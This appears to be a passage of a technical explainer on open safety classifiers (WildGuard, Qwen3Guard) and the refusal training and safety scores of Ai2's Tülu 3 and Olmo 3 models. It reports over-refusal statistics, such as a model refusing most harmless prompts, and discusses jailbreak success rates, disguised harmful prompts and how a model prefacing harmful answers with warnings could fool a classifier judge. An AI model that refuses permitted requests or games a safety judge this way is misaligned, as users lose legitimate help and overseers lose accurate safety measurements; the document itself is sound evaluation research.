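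In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the largest Qwen3Guard model averages an F1 of 90.0 on seven English tests for harmful prompts, against 85.8 for WildGuard. But that average uses the better of Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes on each test, a choice a user could not make without knowing the answers. Averaging the published scores for each mode separately gives 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose, which removes most of the lead. Qwen3Guard has a clearer lead on harmful answers, with 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode against WildGuard's 79.9. The two are about equal on refusals.

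WildGuard does worst on material that Ai2 did not train it for. It is an English-language classifier, and its F1 on RTP-LX, a multilingual test of harmful prompts, drops from 93.9 in English to 17.3 in Arabic. The largest Qwen3Guard reaches 88.4 in Arabic in strict mode. The Qwen Team also tested classifiers on outputs from reasoning models, including the reasoning itself, and WildGuard scored 71.4 while the largest Qwen3Guard scored 84.0. This second gap matters less for Ai2's own tests, because Ai2 removes the reasoning and scores only the final answer.

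OpenAI took a different approach in October 2025. Its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* describes two open-weight models, 20B and 120B, that take a written policy from the user and reason about whether a text breaks it. A conventional classifier like WildGuard usually has to be retrained when the policy changes (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*). According to TechInformed, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and that its own models may be too slow or costly to run on everything.

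In Mozilla.ai's documentation, *gpt-oss-safeguard* has an F1 of 82.5 on a set of prompts that OpenAI published for testing moderation tools. WildGuard's is 72.1, but the comparison is rough because the test set-ups differed and OpenAI made both the prompts and the newer model. The Qwen Team found that WildGuard is too strict on this set, labelling as harmful many prompts that OpenAI's labellers had allowed. It agrees well with the stricter labels of another dataset, Aegis. So part of the gap reflects a disagreement about what counts as harmful, which a user of gpt-oss-safeguard could settle by rewriting the policy.

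*HoloAegis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, August 2026, revised that September) reports more mixed results. It measures AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. WildGuard reached 0.982 on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that resemble them, and 0.963 on ToxicChat. It reached only 0.789 on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that includes copyright violations and phishing.

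This is surprising because Rao and colleagues had reported an F1 of 98.9 for harmful prompts on HarmBench, but all 239 prompts in their version were harmful. With no harmless prompts to mislabel, precision was automatically 100%, and a classifier that labelled everything harmful would have scored perfectly. The older result shows only that WildGuard missed about five of the 239. Calculating AUC requires harmless examples, so it can reveal whether a classifier gives them high scores too. The two studies also used different selections of prompts.

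The newer figure also calls for caution. Li and colleagues were comparing WildGuard with their own method, which they built with labelled examples from each benchmark. That method reached 0.987 on HarmBench but only 0.625 on XSTest. They also calculated WildGuard's scores from the probabilities of the first word of its output, a procedure they say compresses the scores into a narrower range. Still, their result is a good reason not to rely on the 98.9 figure.

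### Who uses WildGuard, and on what terms

Other organizations use WildGuard mainly to score models. The evaluation platform *aiXamine* (2025) tests models on 574 harmful prompts from WildGuardTest and uses WildGuard to label their answers. Alibaba used it to measure the effect of safety training on a small Qwen model. Mozilla.ai's software also supports WildGuard. To avoid treating garbled output as safe, the software blocks an exchange if the classifier's output lacks a readable label for the prompt or, when an answer is under review, for the answer's harm, according to the documentation page *WildGuard*.

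Ai2's *Model Card for WildGuard* lists the licence as Apache 2.0, but to download the weights from Ai2's page, people have to enter their name, organization, location, email address and intended use, and accept the Responsible Use Guidelines. Ai2 then grants access automatically, as it once did for Dolma. People must also agree on the form to use the model for research, although Apache 2.0 has no such limit and Ai2 lists content moderation as an intended purpose. The form's text includes the phrase "low risk artifact(s)", which looks like a remnant of the ImpACT licences.

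WildGuardMix contains harmful answers that people could use to train a harmful model, so Rao and colleagues had a reason to keep some control over the dataset. They planned to require users to accept terms. The files on Ai2's *wildguard* page show that Ai2 had not retrained the classifier by March 2026. It had only added a copy of the 2024 weights in another file format.

### Scoring Ai2's models with Ai2's classifier

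Olmo 3's main safety score is the average of six tests, all of which depend on WildGuard. Ettinger and colleagues use its label for harmful answers on HarmBench and WildGuardTest, and its refusal label on XSTest, WildJailbreak's test set and two other collections of jailbreaks. A model that responds to a harmful request with harmless nonsense therefore passes on HarmBench but fails on the tests that require a refusal.

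The classifier's errors can make two models look more alike than they are, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts, so its true score is 90%. Suppose also that the classifier misses 5% of refusals and mistakes 20% of the other answers for refusals. It then counts 855 of the 900 real refusals, plus 20 of the 100 other answers, for a reported score of 87.5%. For a worse model that refuses only 600 of the prompts, it counts 570 plus 80, or 65%. The errors lower the better model's score by 2.5 points and raise the worse model's by 5, so the measured gap is 22.5 points instead of 30.

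In general, if *s* is the true refusal rate, *m* the share of refusals that the classifier misses, and *f* the share of other answers that it mistakes for refusals, then:

reported score = *s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)*f*

The classifier ranks the models correctly if *m* and *f* are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, but they may well differ between models. Suppose the worse model now starts its harmful answers with a long warning, and the classifier mistakes 40% of them for refusals. The model's reported score rises from 65% to 73%, although it gives out just as much harmful information as before.

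This is a particular risk when the classifier and the model learned from the same data, as they did here. Ai2's SFT data for the Olmo 3 Think models includes 38,315 items from the WildGuard dataset. If that dataset has few examples of some kind of harm, Olmo may not learn to refuse such requests, and WildGuard may not learn to recognize the resulting answers as harmful, so the score would miss those failures. Olmo could also pick up a style of answer that WildGuard learned to label as a refusal. Nobody has shown that either effect inflates Olmo's scores, but a test that relies on WildGuard alone couldn't rule it out.

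Ai2 knew about the overlap. *Tulu 3* (2024), its paper on an earlier post-training recipe, acknowledges in a footnote that WildGuard and WildJailbreak are popular training datasets, and says the scores test whether answers comply with a response filter such as WildGuard. That description is accurate, but it is a narrower claim than saying the model is safe.

Alibaba's researchers were more careful. They used Qwen3Guard to reward a small model, Qwen3-4B, for safe answers, but deliberately chose other judges to measure the result. Before this training, a large general-purpose Qwen model rated 47.5% of the small model's answers to harmful prompts as safe, while WildGuard rated 64.7% as safe. Without human labels, it is impossible to tell which figure is more accurate, but the 17-point gap between the judges is larger than many of the differences developers report between models.

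Ai2 has some protection against this problem because it added four tests for Olmo 3 that do not use WildGuard. StrongReject, a jailbreak test, comes with a classifier made by its creators, and ToxiGen also has its own. The other two tests, on dangerous knowledge and social bias, are multiple-choice, so a simple program can mark them.

Outsiders can also check the scores, because Ai2 publishes both the models and the classifier. Rao and colleagues report only F1, which isn't enough to work out *m* and *f* separately, but anyone can run WildGuard on WildGuardTest and count the two kinds of error. Those rates would apply to answers from 2024 models, though, and Olmo 3 may write its refusals differently. A better check would be to have people label a sample of Olmo 3's own answers and compare their labels with WildGuard's.

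## Tülu 3, an open recipe for teaching a model when to refuse

WildGuard can catch a harmful answer after a model has written it, but teaching the model itself to refuse takes training examples. In early 2024 few good ones were public, and even developers who published the weights of their chat models kept their safety training data private. That June, Ai2 released WildJailbreak, a large public set of such data, along with WildGuard. In November it released Tülu 3, a complete post-training recipe that uses part of WildJailbreak, and it then applied much the same recipe to the chat versions of OLMo 2.

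### The four groups of prompts in WildJailbreak

Jiang, Rao and colleagues describe the dataset in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024). Every prompt is either harmful or harmless, and either plain or worded like a jailbreak.

| Group | Examples | A typical prompt | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful | 50,050 | A request for the names of undercover agents | Refusal |
| Plain, harmless | 50,050 | How to avoid bacteria when preparing raw sushi | Help |
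| Disguised, harmful | 82,728 | A request for a named person's therapy records | Refusal |
| Disguised, harmless | 78,706 | Why left-handed people might face bias at work | Help |

The disguised prompts are based on real users' jailbreaks. GPT-4 wrote the plain prompts and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. The team answered each disguised harmful prompt with the refusal written for its plain version, so a model trained on the data learns to give the same answer however someone words the request.

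Some of the labels are debatable. In one of the paper's examples of a plain harmful prompt, the user asks the model to diagnose whether their symptoms amount to a psychotic disorder. Ai2 treats this as a request the model should refuse, while another developer might want the model to give general information and suggest seeing a doctor. Because the data is public, that developer can find such examples and rewrite the answers.

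The harmless look-alikes keep the model from learning shortcuts. If every training prompt that mentions killing were paired with a refusal, a model could fit the data by refusing whenever the word appeared. It could also learn to refuse anything elaborately worded, a problem Ai2 had guarded against in WildGuard's training data. When the data includes harmless prompts with the same words and style, these shortcuts produce wrong answers, so training steers the model away from them.

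### What happened when Ai2 left a group out

Jiang and colleagues tested this by training a series of models on different parts of the dataset. They started each time from Llama 2 7B, the base of Ai2's Tulu 2 chat model, and used about 300,000 general instruction examples. The full version added 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from each group. The team had first removed every refusal it could find from the general data, because some answers began by declining and then did what the user wanted.

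The results below are percentages, and lower is better in every column. The two columns on disguised prompts use held-out prompts from WildJailbreak, and the last column uses the harmless prompts in XSTest.

| Safety data added | HarmBench requests that succeed | Disguised harmful prompts that succeed | Disguised harmless prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
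| All four groups | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Harmful only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 | 10.0 |
| Plain only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Disguised only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 6.8 |

The model that had seen only harmful examples was the best at resisting disguised attacks, but it also refused more than half of the disguised prompts that were harmless. Adding the harmless groups cut that refusal rate to 1.6% and lowered resistance by 1.5 points. Training on plain prompts alone gave almost no protection against disguised attacks. The model trained only on disguised prompts was partly protected against plain ones, complying with 20.8% of the plain HarmBench requests, compared with 59.1% for the model with no safety data.

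*WILDTEAMING at Scale* concludes that all four groups are necessary. The evidence for the disguised harmless prompts is very strong, but the evidence for the plain harmless ones is much weaker. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so the difference between refusing 8.8% and 10.0% of them is three prompts, and even the model with no safety data refused 8.4%. The best evidence for the plain harmless prompts comes from two models trained without disguised prompts. The one trained on plain harmful prompts alone refused 10.4%, and the one also trained on plain harmless prompts refused 6.4%. This difference of ten prompts is in the expected direction but far from conclusive.

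As with WildGuard, the same system produced the training and test jailbreaks, so the figures for disguised prompts overstate how well the model resists them. Jailbreaks from a different source, the Do-Anything-Now collection, succeeded 14.0% of the time against the model trained on all four groups. That is far below the 66.0% for the model trained without safety data, but eight times the rate on WildJailbreak's own test.

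Surprisingly, a model trained on three older public safety datasets complied with 66.0% of HarmBench requests, more than the model with no safety data. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the datasets did not suit supervised fine-tuning. Most of the data was designed for preference training, where the chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one and can still be a poor answer to imitate.

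The amount of data mattered too. Adding 2,000 examples from WildJailbreak to 150,000 general ones made a large difference, but the model needed up to 60,000 to handle more than 95% of prompts correctly. The added examples had little effect on its general abilities. With the full 200,000, its win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model follows ordinary instructions, fell from 75.9% to 74.6%, while its score on MT-Bench, which tests longer conversations, rose from 5.84 to 6.29 out of 10.

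### The Tülu 3 recipe

Ai2's *Tülu 3* (2024) announced an 8B and a 70B model, along with the data and code for every stage of their post-training. Ai2 built both on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, whose pretraining data is not public, so an outsider can trace a refusal back through post-training but not into pretraining.

Ai2 took 57% of its 939,344 prompts from public datasets and generated the other 43%. For variety, it had a language model write problems from the point of view of different personas, such as a machine learning researcher. Ai2 kept only public datasets with clear licences and dropped any training set that overlapped with more than 2% of its tests. The overlap check can find copied test questions, but it would not exclude training prompts that come from the same generator as the test prompts, as WildJailbreak's do.

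**Supervised fine-tuning.** Ai2 first looked for the best data for each skill separately. It then combined these sets and added or removed data until the weakest skills improved. Three of the sets in the final mix are for safety: 50,000 examples from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from WildGuard's training data and 10,983 from CoCoNot, the dataset on when to decline. Together they make up 11.8% of the mix, much less than the 40% Jiang and colleagues used.

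The Tülu 3 paper reports that safety was largely independent of the model's other skills. When the team retrained without the safety data, the safety score fell and most other scores stayed about the same. The team also found that training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as those in CoCoNot, helped prevent over-refusal. These findings agree with the Tulu 2 experiments, but they only concern fine-tuning, where someone chose the safety examples deliberately.

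For preference training, the next stage, Ai2 took between 200,000 and 300,000 prompts, some from the SFT data and some new. Several models answered each prompt, including Tülu 3's own SFT version, and GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. Ai2 used the answer with the highest average as the chosen response and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. Harmlessness was not among the four criteria, and this stage had no dataset specifically for safety.

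Ai2 found that it helped to use a larger number of distinct prompts, to include prompts the model had not seen in SFT, and to include answers from the model itself. It also compared DPO with PPO, an older method that needs more compute and trains a separate model to score answers. When both were well tuned, they gave roughly similar results, and Ai2 chose DPO mainly because it was simpler and needed less compute.

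**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.** Tülu 3 introduced the last stage under this name. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one. For an instruction such as "write exactly three paragraphs", it counts the paragraphs. The training objective is to maximize

*v*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL

averaged over the prompts *x* and the answers *y* that the model writes. The first term, *v*(*x*, *y*), is the checker's reward, 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the DPO model it started as, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the model could drift into strange text that happens to satisfy the checker.

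This stage raised the 8B model's scores by 1.7 points on MATH, 3.3 on GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) and 1.3 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. None of the stage's roughly 30,000 prompts are about safety. Refusals do not fit the method well, because a program can easily check a sum but deciding whether a refusal was appropriate takes judgement.

### The DPO loss and one worked pair

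For a prompt *x* with a chosen answer *c* and a rejected answer *r*, the training program first gives each answer *y* a score:

*s*(*y*) = (β / |*y*|) × log( π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) )

- π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the answer *y* after the prompt *x*. It is the product of the probabilities of all the answer's tokens.
- π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the reference model gives to the same answer. The reference model is an unchanging copy of the SFT model.
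- |*y*| is the number of tokens in the answer, and log is the natural logarithm.
- β is a constant, which Ai2 set to 5. A larger β makes the loss level off after a smaller change, which keeps the model closer to the reference.

The score is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was at the start, and negative if training has made it less likely. The loss for the pair is then

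loss = −log σ( *s*(*c*) − *s*(*r*) )

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all the pairs. The division by |*y*| is not part of the original DPO method. Ai2 adopted it because it gave better results. Without it, long answers have more influence, because their log-probabilities are sums over more tokens.

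In an invented example, the prompt asks for help with a fraud. The chosen answer is a 20-token refusal and the rejected answer is 100 tokens of instructions. At the start of training, the log-probability is −30 for the refusal and −120 for the instructions. The model is still identical to the reference, so both scores are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693.

After some training, the refusal's log-probability has risen to −28 and that of the instructions has fallen to −125. The scores are now

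*s*(*c*) = 5/20 × (−28 + 30) = 0.5

*s*(*r*) = 5/100 × (−125 + 120) = −0.25

The difference is 0.75, σ(0.75) is 0.679 and the loss has fallen to 0.387. If the judge had preferred the instructions, the two answers would swap places in the formula, and the same probabilities would give a loss of 1.137. Training would then make the refusal less likely. Nothing in the formula depends on whether an answer is safe, so the effect on safety depends on which answers are marked as chosen.

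The example also shows that a model can do well on its training pairs without learning to refuse. Developers usually track the share of pairs in which *s*(*c*) is higher than *s*(*r*), and this pair now counts as a success. But the scores only measure change since the start of training, and the model still assigns a higher average log-probability per token to the harmful instructions (−1.25) than to the refusal (−1.4).

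*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to teach a small Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse with DPO. The second attempt used preference pairs written by the model itself. Its training metrics were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 harmful test requests. The developers later used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on safety examples. The test was small and the model has only a billion parameters, but the result supports Ai2's decision to teach refusals in SFT first.

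DPO can also push a model well beyond its training examples. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a Llama model that averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs where the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, it averaged 81.1, because it had learned that more headings were better. A small but consistent preference for compliance in the pairs could conceivably have a similarly large effect on refusals, though this experiment did not test that.

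### The six safety tests

The safety score for Tülu 3 is the average of the same six WildGuard-marked tests that Ai2 later used for Olmo 3.

- HarmBench is a set of direct harmful requests, on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and copyright. A model does well by not providing what they ask for.
- XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. The model has to refuse the first group and answer the second.
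- WildGuardTest uses the prompts from WildGuard's own test set, both plain and disguised.
- Do-Anything-Now combines jailbreak templates that people have written with harmful requests from HarmBench.
- JailbreakTrigger consists of harmful requests in simpler jailbreak templates. It comes from TrustLLM, a larger collection of tests.
- WildJailbreakTest is the held-out part of WildJailbreak, with 2,000 disguised harmful prompts and 250 disguised harmless ones.

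Each test has the same weight in the average, regardless of how many prompts it has, so the average penalizes over-refusal less than it might seem to. A model that refused everything would get 100 on the four tests that only penalize harmful answers or compliance. It would get 44 on XSTest, because 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe, and 50 on WildJailbreakTest if harmful and harmless prompts count equally there. Its average would be about 82. A high average is therefore a good sign only if the XSTest and WildJailbreakTest scores are also high.

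### How the scores changed from stage to stage

According to the Tülu 3 paper, the models were at their safest after supervised fine-tuning.

| Score (higher is better) | After SFT | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety average, 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Safety average, 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| WildJailbreakTest, 8B | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 |

Most of the loss came with DPO, at both sizes. Reinforcement learning caused a small further loss, even though its tasks were unrelated to harmful requests. The finished models still scored higher than Meta's chat versions of Llama 3.1, which scored 75.2 at 8B and 76.5 at 70B. But this comparison favours Tülu 3, because Ai2 had trained it on data closely related to two of the six tests and Meta presumably had not done the same with Llama.

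Geng and colleagues measured the 8B model again and got nearly the same averages, 93.2 after SFT and 87.3 after DPO. In their breakdown, the score on plain harmful requests hardly changed, going from 96.2 to 95.6, but the score on jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 79.1.

Judging by the arithmetic, the jailbreak score appears to be the average of three tests. If so, the three scores fell by a total of 33 points. WildJailbreakTest fell by only 5.6, so Do-Anything-Now and JailbreakTrigger must have fallen by an average of about 14 points each. The model had seen 50,000 examples from the system that produced WildJailbreakTest and had much less practice with the other kinds of jailbreak. DPO may therefore have mostly weakened the resistance that the model had generalized to unfamiliar attacks, with less effect on the resistance it had practised directly.

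Ai2's older models had shown the same pattern. When Jiang and colleagues tested existing chat models on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts in mid-2024, the DPO version of Tulu 2 did worse than the SFT version at every size. Attacks succeeded 63.5% of the time against the 7B model before DPO and 67.8% after. The rate rose from 59.8% to 68.2% at 13B and from 60.4% to 68.5% at 70B. But DPO had sharply reduced toxic text about minorities on the first OLMo, so it does not make every kind of safety worse.

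Ai2 accepted the loss because DPO improved much else, raising the 8B model's GSM8K score, for example, from 76.2 to 84.3. Ai2 says it tuned this stage to maximize average performance on its development tests. In the paper's main results, safety is one of twelve entries, so a six-point fall there lowers the overall average by only half a point. A developer who cared more about refusals could have given safety more weight or stopped at the SFT model. Anyone can still use the Tülu 3 SFT model, since Ai2 published the weights from each stage.

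### What later recipes changed

These scores are now mainly of historical interest because the base models date from July 2024 and Ai2 has since changed its recipe, starting with the preference data. Rating the answers with GPT-4o had cost about $10,000, and many of the answers came from models of around 70 billion weights. Geng and colleagues instead used a Qwen model with 3 billion weights to write the chosen answers and one with 1.5 billion to write the rejected ones, with no judge comparing them. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation. Tülu 3's 8B SFT model, trained on these pairs, matched the finished Tülu 3's average score on eleven benchmarks.

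Ai2 used the same idea for the preference data of Olmo 3, with a larger gap between the two Qwen models. The method removes GPT-4o's judgments from the data, but it does not put any more weight on safety. On a harmful prompt, the larger model's answer is chosen even if the smaller model's is safer.

Other developers have deliberately put refusals into the preference data. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small language model, compares two ways of making preference pairs with refusals. Both use a refusal as the chosen answer and contrast it with an unsuitable answer from the model. In the first method a person writes the refusal, and in the second the SFT model writes it when instructed to refuse. The developers adopted the second method. A likely advantage is that both answers are in the model's own style, so they differ mainly in the refusal.

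The quality of these pairs seems to matter more than their number. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) used DPO to train a small Qwen model to resist attacks that suppress refusals. The attacks still succeeded 25.0% of the time with 5,000 pairs from the full dataset, and 24.0% of the time with 1,000 carefully selected pairs. On Llama 3.1 8B, 5,406 filtered pairs also gave better results than the larger original set. But safety pairs, like helpfulness pairs, can go too far. After DPO, the small Qwen model's over-refusal rate was 69%. Adding refusals to the preference data without harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones would risk bringing back the over-refusal that WildJailbreak's harmless groups had corrected in fine-tuning.

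## How Olmo 3 performs on safety tests

For Olmo 3, Ai2 kept the safety prompts from Tülu 3 but replaced most of the answers. The resulting chat versions refuse most harmful requests, while the first 32B reasoning version complied with about three quarters of the harmful requests worded as jailbreaks. These are Ai2's own results, which Ettinger and colleagues report separately for each test.

### The safety prompts in Dolci

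The prompts again come from WildJailbreak, WildGuard's training data and CoCoNot. They make up a much smaller share of the SFT data than the 11.8% in Tülu 3, mainly because Ai2 added a lot of mathematics, code and instruction-following data.

| Dolci set | Safety prompts | All prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think SFT, 7B | 89,642 | 2,268,468 | 4.0% |
| Think SFT, 32B | 86,224 | 2,253,916 | 3.8% |
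| Think DPO | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
| Instruct SFT | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| Instruct DPO | 26,671 | 259,922 | 10.3% |

The reinforcement-learning sets cover mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat, but have no safety category. The chat portion may include some harmful prompts, because Ai2 took part of it from Tülu 3's SFT data. Ai2 also used 1.1 billion tokens of Tülu 3 data in midtraining, so even the base model has probably seen some refusals.

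For the Think models, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 wrote new reasoning and a new answer for each safety prompt in the SFT data. WildJailbreak had paired every disguised harmful prompt with the refusal written for its plain version. R1's answers replaced those refusals, and R1 may have complied with some of the prompts. Ai2 filtered R1's answers for problems such as repetition, truncation and mentions of other developers, but the filtering statistics show no safety-specific check for these three datasets. For the Instruct models, Ai2 replaced answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 with answers from GPT-4.1, presumably including those in WildJailbreak.

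For the Think preference pairs, Qwen 3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen 3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. This works well for general skills. Ettinger and colleagues tested it on an early 7B model that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Fine-tuning the model on the chosen answers alone lowered its average to 64.5, while training it with DPO on the pairs raised its average to 72.9. But none of the ten benchmarks tests safety, and Qwen 3 32B is a poor model to learn refusals from. In Ai2's tests it refused only 12.6% of disguised harmful prompts, so the chosen answer to such a prompt will usually be harmful. If the smaller model also complies but does so less competently, the pair trains Olmo to give more competent harmful help.

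The Instruct pairs include answers from the same two Qwen models with reasoning switched off. Ai2 added pairs for which four models, two of them deliberately weak, answered each prompt and GPT-4.1 picked the best and worst answers. Ai2 also added some multi-turn conversations.

### Harmful text in the pretraining data

Ai2 did little to keep harmful material out of the web pages used for pretraining. It removed 0.9% of the original pool because the pages' addresses matched blocklists for spam and adult content. Most of its other filters dealt with length, repetition, symbols, language and duplicates. Ai2 then used a classifier to sort the pages into 24 topics, including adult content, and used the topics to decide how much of each to include in the training mix. For the scientific PDFs, Ai2 used language models to look for private information such as government ID numbers, and removed 4.9%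 of the documents.

When Ettinger and colleagues describe this web data, they mention no classifier for toxic text and no filter for dangerous knowledge, such as methods for growing pathogens. They also gave science and technology pages much more weight than they have on the web, and 13.6% of the pretraining tokens come from academic PDFs. The model could therefore have been trained on any hazardous knowledge in the scientific literature.

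Ai2 was stricter with the chat data used in post-training. It removed conversations labeled unsafe in WildChat, a collection of real users' chats. The filtering step that includes this check removed 14.6% of one batch of WildChat prompts and 48.1% of another.

### Safety scores at each stage of training

The safety average below covers the six tests Ai2 used for Tülu 3. The other two columns come from one of those tests, WildJailbreakTest, and show the share of disguised harmful prompts the model refused and the share of disguised harmless prompts it answered. Higher is better in every column, and each figure is the mean of three runs.

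| Model and stage | Safety average | Harmful refused | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B, after SFT | 65.8 | 23.4 | 99.1 |
| Think 7B, after DPO | 67.7 | 27.5 | 98.5 |
| Think 7B, finished | 70.7 | 39.0 | 98.8 |
| Think 32B, after SFT | 64.8 | 17.6 | 99.2 |
| Think 32B, after DPO | 65.3 | 17.5 | 99.6 |
| Think 32B, finished (3.0) | 68.8 | 25.6 | 99.7 |
| Think 32B, finished (3.1) | 83.6 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
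| Instruct 7B, after SFT | 89.5 | 80.9 | 88.1 |
| Instruct 7B, after DPO | 89.9 | 72.5 | 96.4 |
| Instruct 7B, finished | 87.6 | 69.1 | 98.0 |
| Instruct 32B, after SFT | 92.1 | 83.5 | 86.9 |
| Instruct 32B, after DPO | 88.9 | 51.5 | 99.6 |
| Instruct 32B, finished (3.1) | 89.5 | 60.5 | 98.8 |

DPO weakened the Instruct models' resistance to jailbreaks, as it had with Tülu 3. After DPO, the 7B model's score on the Do-Anything-Now jailbreaks fell from 90.0 to 82.9, and it refused fewer disguised harmful prompts. But its score on the plain requests in HarmBench rose from 87.7 to 94.3, and it refused fewer harmless prompts. Its average safety score therefore rose slightly, from 89.5 to 89.9, despite the weaker jailbreak resistance.

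The Think models were much less resistant to jailbreaks after SFT. The 32B model scored only 16.7 on Do-Anything-Now, and DPO changed this by about one point. Reinforcement learning then made both Think models somewhat safer on average, whereas it had made the Tülu 3 models slightly less safe.

### How an average can hide the trade-off

On WildJailbreakTest, the original Olmo 3 Think 32B complied with roughly 1,490 of the 2,000 harmful prompts and refused about one of the 250 harmless ones. Ai2 scores this test by averaging the percentage of harmful prompts refused and the percentage of harmless prompts answered. The model scored 62.7, compared with the 50 that a model would get by answering every prompt.

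K2-V2, a fully open 70B model from the LLM360 project, fails in the opposite way. It refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones. It still has the highest safety average of the models Ai2 compared with Olmo 3 Think 32B.

| Model | Safety average | Harmful refused | Harmless answered | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 83.6 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 90.5 |
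| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning on | 69.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Think | 82.7 | 47.0 | 94.0 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 63.6 | 13.7 | 99.2 | 79.1 |
| K2-V2 70B Instruct | 88.5 | 99.6 | 5.7 | 90.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 89.5 | 60.5 | 98.8 | 91.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning off | 81.6 | 25.7 | 99.3 | 86.9 |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Instruct | 85.8 | 40.2 | 98.7 | 90.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.8 | 17.4 | 99.5 | 84.6 |
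| Apertus 70B | 77.1 | 50.9 | 93.7 | 81.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 84.2 | 50.3 | 99.1 | 87.4 |

K2-V2 does well on average because four of the six tests never penalize a refusal. It also got 87.9% on XSTest, where the harmless prompts are short and plain, so it must have answered at least 78% of those. It wrongly refuses harmless prompts mainly when they are elaborately worded, which it seems to treat as a sign of harm. WildJailbreak's disguised harmless examples should prevent this shortcut.

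A better summary of each pair is the share of harmful prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused. A model that refused harmful and harmless prompts equally often would score 0. K2-V2 scores 5.3, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning on scores 12.6, the original Olmo 3 Think 32B scores 25.3, and Olmo 3.1 Think scores 64.0.

This measure also shows that DPO affected the two Instruct models differently. For the 7B model, the measure barely changed, from 69.0 to 68.9. The model became more willing to answer both kinds of prompt but separated them about as well as before. For the 32B model, the measure fell from 70.4 to 51.1, and reinforcement learning recovered less than half of the loss.

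The best balance depends on what people ask. Suppose a service receives 10,000 elaborately worded prompts, 100 of them harmful. At the rates in the table, Olmo 3 Think 32B would refuse about 26 of the harmful prompts and 30 of the harmless ones, while Olmo 3.1 Think would refuse about 72 of the harmful prompts and 762 of the harmless ones. Olmo 3.1 Think would therefore stop 46 more harmful answers but make over 700 more needless refusals. That is worthwhile if the harm is severe, but not if most of the harmful prompts ask for rude jokes.

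The evaluation platform *aiXamine* reports over-refusal separately, using four tests. Two open-weight GPT models scored notably low on one of these, OR-Bench, despite doing well on others. So a developer that reports over-refusal separately still needs several kinds of harmless prompts to measure it properly.

### Why the reasoning models refused less

Ai2 trained the Instruct models starting from the Think SFT models. At the 7B size, this further round of SFT used safety prompts from the same three datasets as the Think models' SFT, but it raised the share of disguised harmful prompts refused from 23.4% to 80.9%. The prompts alone therefore can't explain why the Think models did so badly.

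One possible cause is the reasoning itself. Qwen 3 32B can run with or without reasoning, and turning it off raised the model's safety average from 69.0 to 81.6 and its Do-Anything-Now score from 59.0 to 87.7, with no change to the weights. But reasoning does not always lower safety scores. Qwen 3 VL 8B comes in separate reasoning and chat versions, and the reasoning version has the higher safety average, 82.9 against 77.7.

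The other likely cause is that Olmo was trained on DeepSeek R1's answers. The "DeepSeek R1 32B" in the table is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, and it refused only 13.7% of the disguised harmful prompts. A 7B model trained the same way refused 4.5%. If R1 often complied with the prompts in WildJailbreak, its answers would have taught Olmo to comply too. Ai2 publishes the data and the code, so anyone could test this by replacing R1's answers to harmful prompts with refusals and repeating the SFT stage.

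Ai2's experiments on mixing the SFT data do not settle the matter, because Ettinger and colleagues give no safety scores for them. They report that adding safety prompts raised the average for other skills from 39.2 to 40.9 for Think and lowered it from 29.0 to 27.0 for Instruct.

### What changed in Olmo 3.1

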